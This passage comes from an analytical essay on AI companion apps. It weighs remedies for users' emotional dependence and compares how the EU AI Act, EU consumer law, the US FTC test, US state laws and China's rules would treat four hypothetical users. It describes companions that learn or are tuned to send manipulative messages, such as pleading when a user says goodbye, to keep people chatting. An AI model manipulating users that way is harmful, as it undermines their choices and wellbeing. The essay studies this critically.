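which requires p to be above 50%. With a chance of 40%, it would have been better for Ben never to download the app, but it would be worse to take it away from him now. For Dev, p is close to zero.

The closures may also have been harder to bear because other people didn't take the loss seriously. Chen Yu, a doctoral student who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that society doesn't recognise this kind of grief, and that users can recover only when somebody acknowledges it. She wants platforms to give people ways to mourn, save their memories and move their characters elsewhere.

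Some people also doubted the government's motives. Song Wenxin, a designer in Chengdu, told the Associated Press that she suspected the government wanted women to have more children. Whether or not she is right, people who think a rule serves the government's interests are unlikely to accept that it is for their own good.

### Remedies compared

The remedies in the table run roughly from those that take least from a user who endorses the bond to those that take most.

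| Remedy | What a user who endorses the bond loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of how the company encourages attachment | Perhaps some of the illusion | People may know about a tactic and still give in to it |
| Easy exit | Nothing | It helps only those who want to leave |
| Portable memories | Nothing | The copy may not feel like the same companion |
| Break reminders | A moment's attention | Users can dismiss them |
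| Limits on specific tactics | Messages that some users enjoy | Companies can invent new tactics |
| Bans | The companion | The most dependent users suffer most |

Mill thought the state could require warning labels on poisons without violating anyone's liberty, because a buyer can't wish not to know that a substance is poisonous. The same reasoning supports telling Chloe about the tests, though this may not protect her much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, also by Dworkin, mentions a study of end-of-life care in which a default option influenced people just as much after they learned that somebody had chosen it because it is usually effective. Chloe might likewise stay to hear one more thing from her companion even if she understands exactly why it has more to say.

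It is hard to object to a rule that makes companions accept a goodbye, because the rule helps users do what they just said they want to do. In the experiment on goodbyes, most people who kept talking after a manipulative reply were repeating that they wanted to leave.

Portable memories are unusual because they protect the bond while weakening the company's hold over the user, but they protect it only partly. 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026) explains that a chat log records what a character has said but not how it would answer next, which depends on the model, the memory system and the safety rules behind it. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, its users could export their data, but the company didn't promise that their characters could continue elsewhere. Doubao's users could move some of their data to Maoxiang but not the characters' memories of their conversations,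 and Li said it wasn't the same.

China's rules require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Ben, who talks for three hours every evening, would see one each night, and it is unclear whether he would do anything but dismiss it. The wording also matters. "You have been talking for two hours" gives him a fact he may have missed. "Why not see a friend?" would be a reasonable suggestion for Ben, but it would be cruel to say to Dev.

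Users can also set limits for themselves. Dworkin recalls Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him, because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him. Someone who wants to sleep more could ask the app on Sunday to lock at eleven every night that week, even if they later ask it not to. The lock overrides what they want at eleven, but only because they asked for it. A law could require companies to offer such a lock without making anybody use it.

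Limits on particular tactics go further because they apply to everyone. Ana might enjoy being told that she is leaving too soon, and a rule against such messages would spoil a game she understands. Letting informed users turn these messages back on would solve most of that problem.

Under Dworkin's principle of the least restrictive alternative, a society that can achieve its aim without restricting liberty must do so, even at great expense or inconvenience. A government should therefore try the milder remedies before it considers a ban. If they all failed, it could forbid companies to take on new users but let existing users keep their companions. That would spare Li and Chen their grief, but somebody who became housebound the following year could not get a companion like Dev's.

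## How legal tests of harm treat willing dependence

Few laws forbid AI companions for adults. Most of the relevant ones restrict how a company may treat its users. Depending on the law, a regulator may have to prove that users suffered harm, that the company interfered with their choices, or only that the product makes people dependent. The same messages that keep a contented user online can therefore be lawful under one rule and unlawful under another.

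Most EU rules that apply to AI companions are general. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, noted in May that the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions.

### Distorted choices and significant harm in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited certain manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 5(1)(a), a regulator has to establish four things:

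1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission understands these conditions. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the guidelines, a system can meet the first condition even if nobody intended it to manipulate anyone, because it may have learned manipulative techniques in training. This is relevant to companions that learn by trial and error which replies keep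 people talking.

The guidelines count psychological harm as well as physical and financial harm. One of their examples is a companion app that imitates human emotions, makes its users emotionally dependent and encourages behaviour resembling addiction, which may lead to serious harm such as suicidal behaviour. In this example, dependence is a cause of harm rather than the harm itself. A regulator who found only that Ana would be distraught to lose her companion would still have to show how her dependence had harmed her.

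Teo and colleagues also note that, under the guidelines, significant harm may emerge over time and is assessed case by case. This helps Ben, whose friendships lapsed over several years. But there must also be a plausible or reasonably likely causal link, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission’s Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). A regulator would have to separate the effects of the messages on Ben from those of grief.

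The Act's wording helps settle the baseline. The harm has to come from the distorted decisions, so the comparison is with the same companion without the manipulative techniques. On Ben's invented scores, the loss is 10 points, but we can't tell from the Act whether that is significant.

The article also contains no exception for users who are glad of the result. The Act's introductory recitals protect lawful medical practices, such as psychological treatment, when the patient explicitly consents. A companion company can't claim that protection by asking Ben to tick a box. His approval could still help the company indirectly, as evidence that he has suffered no significant harm.

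Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative or deceptive technique. Dev may count as vulnerable if the illness that keeps him indoors is a disability, although he would struggle to show harm when his alternative is having no one to talk to. Ben has a stronger complaint but may not count as vulnerable, because bereavement isn't obviously a social or economic situation.

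### Impaired choice without proof of harm

EU consumer law comes much closer to an autonomy-based account of manipulation. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. As in the AI Act, distortion means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently than they otherwise would. But a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone ended up worse off.

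The decision must be "transactional", a term the Commission has long read to include decisions that don't involve money. Its new proposal to replace the directive would expressly include the decision to continue using a service, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Chloe makes such a decision each time she reads a message and keeps using the service.

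Chloe's contentment is not much of a defence for the company if its messages would lead a reasonably attentive person to stay when they had meant to leave, because the test is the likely effect on the average consumer. The company might do better to argue that an extra minute of chat isn't a material distortion.

The EU's ban on dark patterns, which are interface designs that deceive or manipulate users, also requires no proof of harm. The ban, in Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, probably doesn't protect users of most companion apps. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the consumer directive already covers. An app in which each user talks privately to a chatbot is unlikely to count as an online platform under the Digital Services Act.

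On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act to close this gap. Article 10 would forbid businesses from designing online interfaces in ways "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". Under the Act, the Commission could add tactics to a list of designs that are always unfair, and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some widespread infringements. If it listed the message that hints at one more thing to say, nobody would need to investigate how that message affected Chloe.

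The proposal would also help Ben, because its test of vulnerability includes "any specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair someone's judgement. A recent widower fits that description far better than the one in Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act.

By contrast, Article 13 of the proposal would prohibit personalised prices based on profiling only if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the company knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is vulnerable. A company that charged Dev double because he had nobody else to talk to could therefore argue that it had exploited him without harming him.

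The proposal also deals with "addictive design". *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that the term had never appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text before the Commission used it in this proposal and another one that autumn. Users would be able to turn off addictive features, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026). The day before the proposal's publication, Shi Zhengcheng of the Chinese news service 财联社 reported that a leaked draft also covered AI systems that simulate personal relationships to prolong conversations.

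An off switch gives the user's approval more weight than any of the other rules do. Ana could leave the affectionate messages on because she enjoys them, and the woman who told Chen and Hiniker that she was trying to use her companion less could turn them off. But Ben would probably never use the switch. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) similarly argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal as a whole leaves too much responsibility with users.

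The Commission also justifies the proposal partly by its effects on welfare. In its impact assessment, it estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, including the value of lost time. By that measure, Chloe's eight hours a year count as a loss even if she never misses them.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to take positions, and the rules would apply a year after they enter into force.

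### Substantial injury in the United States

A US regulator who wants to call a practice unfair has to begin with harm. Under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the Commission (FTC) may declare a practice unfair only if three conditions hold:

- It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh it.

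The first condition is a serious obstacle for Ben. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC said that substantial injury usually means losing money or facing a risk to health or safety, and that emotional effects alone will not ordinarily be enough. The loss of his friends might therefore count for little unless it led to something like depression. Chloe has lost even less, though the FTC accepts that a small harm to a great many people can be substantial. If a million users each lost eight hours a year, they would lose eight million hours in total, but the agency would still have to persuade a court that time spent in pleasant conversation is an injury.

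The user's choice matters under the second condition. A company could say that Ana knows how companions work and can leave whenever she likes, so she could reasonably avoid any injury. Dependence weakens this argument, because the harder it is for her to leave, the less reasonable it is to expect her to. The argument fails for Chloe, who can't guard against tests she doesn't know about. It is stronger once she has learned about them and decided to stay.

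The third condition means that whether Ben has a case can depend on the company's other customers. Suppose a company has 100 users, and its messages cost each user like Ben 10 points of welfare while giving everyone else 1 point of enjoyment. If n users are like Ben, the losses exceed the benefits when

10n > 100 − n

which is true if there are at least ten of them. With nine, the messages pass this part of the test, although each of the nine is exactly as badly off as before. Under EU consumer law, the company couldn't defend a manipulative message by adding up how much other users enjoyed it.

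The FTC can also act against deception without proving injury. It has to show only that a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. That might be a better route in Chloe's case, if a reasonable customer would assume that nobody was choosing messages to stop her from leaving.

Regulators in the United States and Europe have so far concentrated on problems other than willing dependence. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots, mainly to learn how the chatbots affect children and teenagers. The same year, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million for breaches that included processing personal data without a valid legal basis and failing to check users' ages.

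### State laws on companions

American states have begun to pass laws on AI companions, but these offer little to an adult who is content to be dependent. California's SB 243, which has applied since 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over many conversations. A general-purpose assistant may therefore qualify.

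Child AI Safeguards lists the law's main duties as monitoring for suicidal thoughts, referring users to crisis services and filtering explicit content for minors. Operators must also make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. For users they know to be minors, they must provide break reminders at least every three hours. These duties apply whether or not a user is attached to the companion or approves of that attachment.

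An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving users unpredictable rewards or encouraging them to use the product more. Legislators removed this provision before the bill passed. The provision would have protected Chloe without requiring her to prove harm, but it might also have deprived Ana of some messages she enjoys. Under the current law, people can sue if a breach injures them, but Chloe's company hasn't breached any of the remaining duties.

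New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the companion isn't human, which all four of our users already know. Washington's HB 2225, passed in 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027, addresses the user's bond with the companion more directly, but only for minors. Operators will have to take reasonable measures to stop companions from using manipulative techniques on minors, such as acting lonely or hurt when a child wants to end a conversation. Like Washington's law, Oregon's SB 1546, also passed in 2026, combines basic safeguards for everyone with special protections for minors.

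Legislators may have found it easier to agree about children because they did not have to decide whether the user's approval counts. Hardly anyone would think it acceptable for a companion to beg a fourteen-year-old to stay, even if she were content with it.

### Rules against dependence itself

China has gone furthest in regulating adults' dependence. Its measures on humanlike AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, apply to systems that imitate human personality and provide ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the measures article by article. Providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors. They may offer them to adults, but may not induce emotional dependence in users of any age.

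It is less clear whether dependence alone is enough for a breach. In the law firm's English version of Article 8, providers must not engage in "inducing emotional dependency or addiction, and damaging users' real interpersonal relationships". Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) has "or" before the last item. If "and" is right and a breach requires both, Ben's company is in breach but Ana's isn't, because Ana sees her friends as often as ever. If "or" is right, a company that induced Ana's dependence is in breach even though her life is going well.

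The word "inducing" is also ambiguous. A provider induces dependence if it tests messages to find out which ones people can't resist. But Ana might have come to depend on a companion simply because it was pleasant, always available and remembered what she told it. If those features count as inducement, it is hard to see how anyone could lawfully sell a worthwhile companion.

According to the law firm, there is no exception for adults who approve of their dependence. Harm matters more in setting the penalty than in deciding whether a company has broken the rules. Serious violations, or a refusal to correct them, can bring fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and the maximum doubles if the violation endangers life or health and has harmful consequences. Even 100,000 yuan, about $15,000, is no more than a company might earn in a year from 450 users who chat as much as Ben. The authorities can also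 suspend a service, which is a much greater threat.

Another clause in Article 8 resembles the EU AI Act. It prohibits using emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions that harm users' legitimate rights and interests. A separate rule requires the provider to stop promptly when a user asks to exit, and not to obstruct them by continuing the interaction. This rule is simpler because nobody has to decide whether the user is dependent, manipulated or worse off. A provider whose companion answers "Goodnight" with a plea to stay has probably broken it.

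The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026, also addresses dependence, but only to protect minors. Article 14 would require providers to avoid designs and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). This requirement would apply to companions and general conversational chatbots accessible to minors. By default, these systems also could not reuse what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety required it.

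Like China's ban, this test doesn't require a regulator to prove any further harm, and a child's approval wouldn't excuse the design. Because the duty applies to services that minors can use, a company that didn't want to check ages might make its companion less affectionate for adults too. Ana could then lose something she values because of a law meant to protect minors.

Australia's government has proposed banning chatbots that try to create "emotional intimacy", according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*. Critics call the plan "Orwellian". Intimacy is a broader target than dependence, because a person can confide in a companion every week and still give it up without much trouble.

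### The four users under each test

In the table's hypothetical cases, all four companions send messages chosen because they stop people from leaving, and a regulator could prove the facts. Several tests concern consumers in general, so each user's column describes a case in which all of the company's customers resemble that user. The last column shows what each test's result depends on.

| Test | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Follows |
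|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No breach | Possible breach | No breach | No breach, unless he loses something like his health | Both welfare and autonomy |
| EU unfair practices rules | Breach only if the messages sway informed users | Likely breach | Likely breach | Likely breach | Autonomy |
| US unfairness test | No breach | Possible breach, if his losses are substantial | Doubtful, since she has lost only time | No breach | Welfare, limited by choice |
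| China's ban on inducing dependence | Breach, unless it requires damaged relationships | Likely breach | As for Ana | As for Ana | Dependence, and perhaps welfare |
| China's exit rule | Likely breach | Likely breach | Likely breach | Likely breach | Autonomy |
| Proposed KIDS Act, Article 14 | Not aimed at adults | Not aimed at adults | Not aimed at adults | Not aimed at adults | Dependence |
| California's SB 243 | No breach | No breach | No breach | No breach | Information and safety |

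Chloe and Ben show most clearly how the tests differ. Chloe has a good case under rules that protect choice and almost none under rules that require harm. Ben has at least an arguable case under every rule that covers an adult's dependence, but his may be the hardest to prove, because he would have to show what his life would have been like without the messages.

The AI Act and the US test both combine welfare and choice, but only the AI Act requires a regulator to show that the company distorted people's decisions. Under the US test, the regulator need only show that people couldn't reasonably avoid the injury. An app that suddenly deleted everyone's companion could meet that condition without manipulating anyone.

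A user's sincere approval is not a complete defence under any of these tests. It can suggest that there was no significant harm, or that the user could have avoided the injury by leaving. Under the rules that protect choice, approval matters little unless it shows that the company's messages wouldn't have misled or pressured people.

### Single decisions and long relationships

Article 5(1)(a) applies well to someone who buys something they would otherwise have refused. Teo and colleagues argue that it applies poorly to AI companions, because its focus on decisions leaves out the emotional side of the bond, and because the harms of that bond come from continued interaction rather than a single transaction.

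Suppose that without the messages, there would be a 2% chance each evening that Ben would phone an old friend, and the messages reduce it to 1%. On any given evening, he almost certainly wouldn't have phoned anyway, so a regulator couldn't identify a decision that the company had changed. Over a year, though, he makes about four fewer calls:

365 × (0.02 − 0.01) ≈ 4

Four calls might be enough to keep a friendship alive. The guidelines let the regulator count accumulated harm, but it must still link that harm to decisions Ben would not otherwise have made. It could use statistics from thousands of users, but the company is more likely to have these than the regulator or Ben.

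The law also tends to define in advance who is vulnerable, for example by age or disability. Teo and colleagues describe "emergent vulnerabilities", which arise from the interaction itself. Ana was an ordinary customer in her first week, and she became vulnerable to a price rise only because she grew attached. The new vulnerability test in the Digital Fairness Act is more flexible, but it refers to misfortunes and grave circumstances, and it would be odd to call a happy attachment either.

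They also doubt that prohibitions should depend on effects that vary so much between people. A company has to know whether a companion is lawful before releasing it, yet the same product may comfort Dev and isolate Ben. The US approach deals with this variation by adding up gains and losses, but this means Dev's comfort counts against Ben's complaint.

Hong Wu, a legal scholar at Oxford, likewise argues that the EU's legal framework, which is built on individual rights and product safety, does not suit harm that arises within a relationship or vulnerability that develops over time (article abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI*, 2026). For companions used in mental health, Wu proposes a "relational duty of care". The duty would arise when a user is in serious need and would fall mainly on the company operating the app.

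A duty of this kind would let a court consider the whole relationship, including what Ben's company knew about his isolation after two years and whether it kept sending him the same messages. Chloe isn't in serious need, so the duty would do less for her, and she would still have to rely on rules against manipulation. The duty could also encourage companies to intrude on people like Ana, if the safest way to avoid liability was to keep checking whether they were all right.

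Teo and colleagues think the deeper problem is that nobody has worked out a theory of harm and benefit for AI companions that explains what may be harmful about them, for whom and in which circumstances. They want the theory to draw on psychology, computer science, law and ethics. They also want it to address what they call "intimacy capitalism", the power of companies to change or end a relationship at will, or to charge more once a user depends on it.

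More research would answer some of these questions, such as how often companions displace friends. But legislators couldn't use it to determine whether Ben's contentment makes up for the friendships, or whether Chloe has lost anything. If a law refers to "significant harm" without addressing such questions, judges and regulators will have to decide them case by case.

### Telling attachment from dependence

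Rules that name dependence don't need a theory of harm, but they require a way to recognise dependence. Roeingh considers this the hardest problem for the KIDS Act. The proposal doesn't ban emotional engagement, so a child may return to a companion and take comfort from it. The concern begins when comfort turns into reliance, and a provider has to predict before release whether a design is likely to cause that. The same design may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently.

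In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used friendlier chatbots were sadder to stop, but their emotional and social health was no worse. If legislators applied a rule like Article 14 to adults, a regulator might treat that sadness as a sign of growing dependence and object to the design. A regulator applying the AI Act would find little evidence of harm in the same results.

Patrick Grady of the think tank ITIF (2026) makes a similar objection to the Digital Fairness Act, arguing that the Commission confuses addiction with attention and engagement. Grady asks why a definition of addictive features based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use would not also cover a gripping book or television series. The objection is fair if "excessive" just means a lot, but weaker if the rule concerns people who keep using a product after deciding to stop. A company can observe this when someone says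 goodbye and is still typing ten minutes later.

It is much harder for a company to observe whether someone could give up a companion. Under China's measures, providers must respond when a user shows signs of excessive dependence. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 users are excessively dependent, and that a detection system flags 90% of them, along with 10% of everyone else. It will flag 18 dependent users and 98 others, so the share of flagged users who really are dependent is

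18 / (18 + 98) ≈ 16%

These numbers are invented, but any system looking for a fairly rare condition will have this problem unless it is extremely accurate. If the system only reminds users that the companion is artificial, the 98 can ignore it, but if it makes the companion colder or locks accounts, most of the people affected will not have been dependent.

Even a perfect detector couldn't tell Ana from Ben, since both are strongly dependent. The company would also need to know whether they still see their friends, and it could find that out only by asking them or by watching them more closely than either would want.
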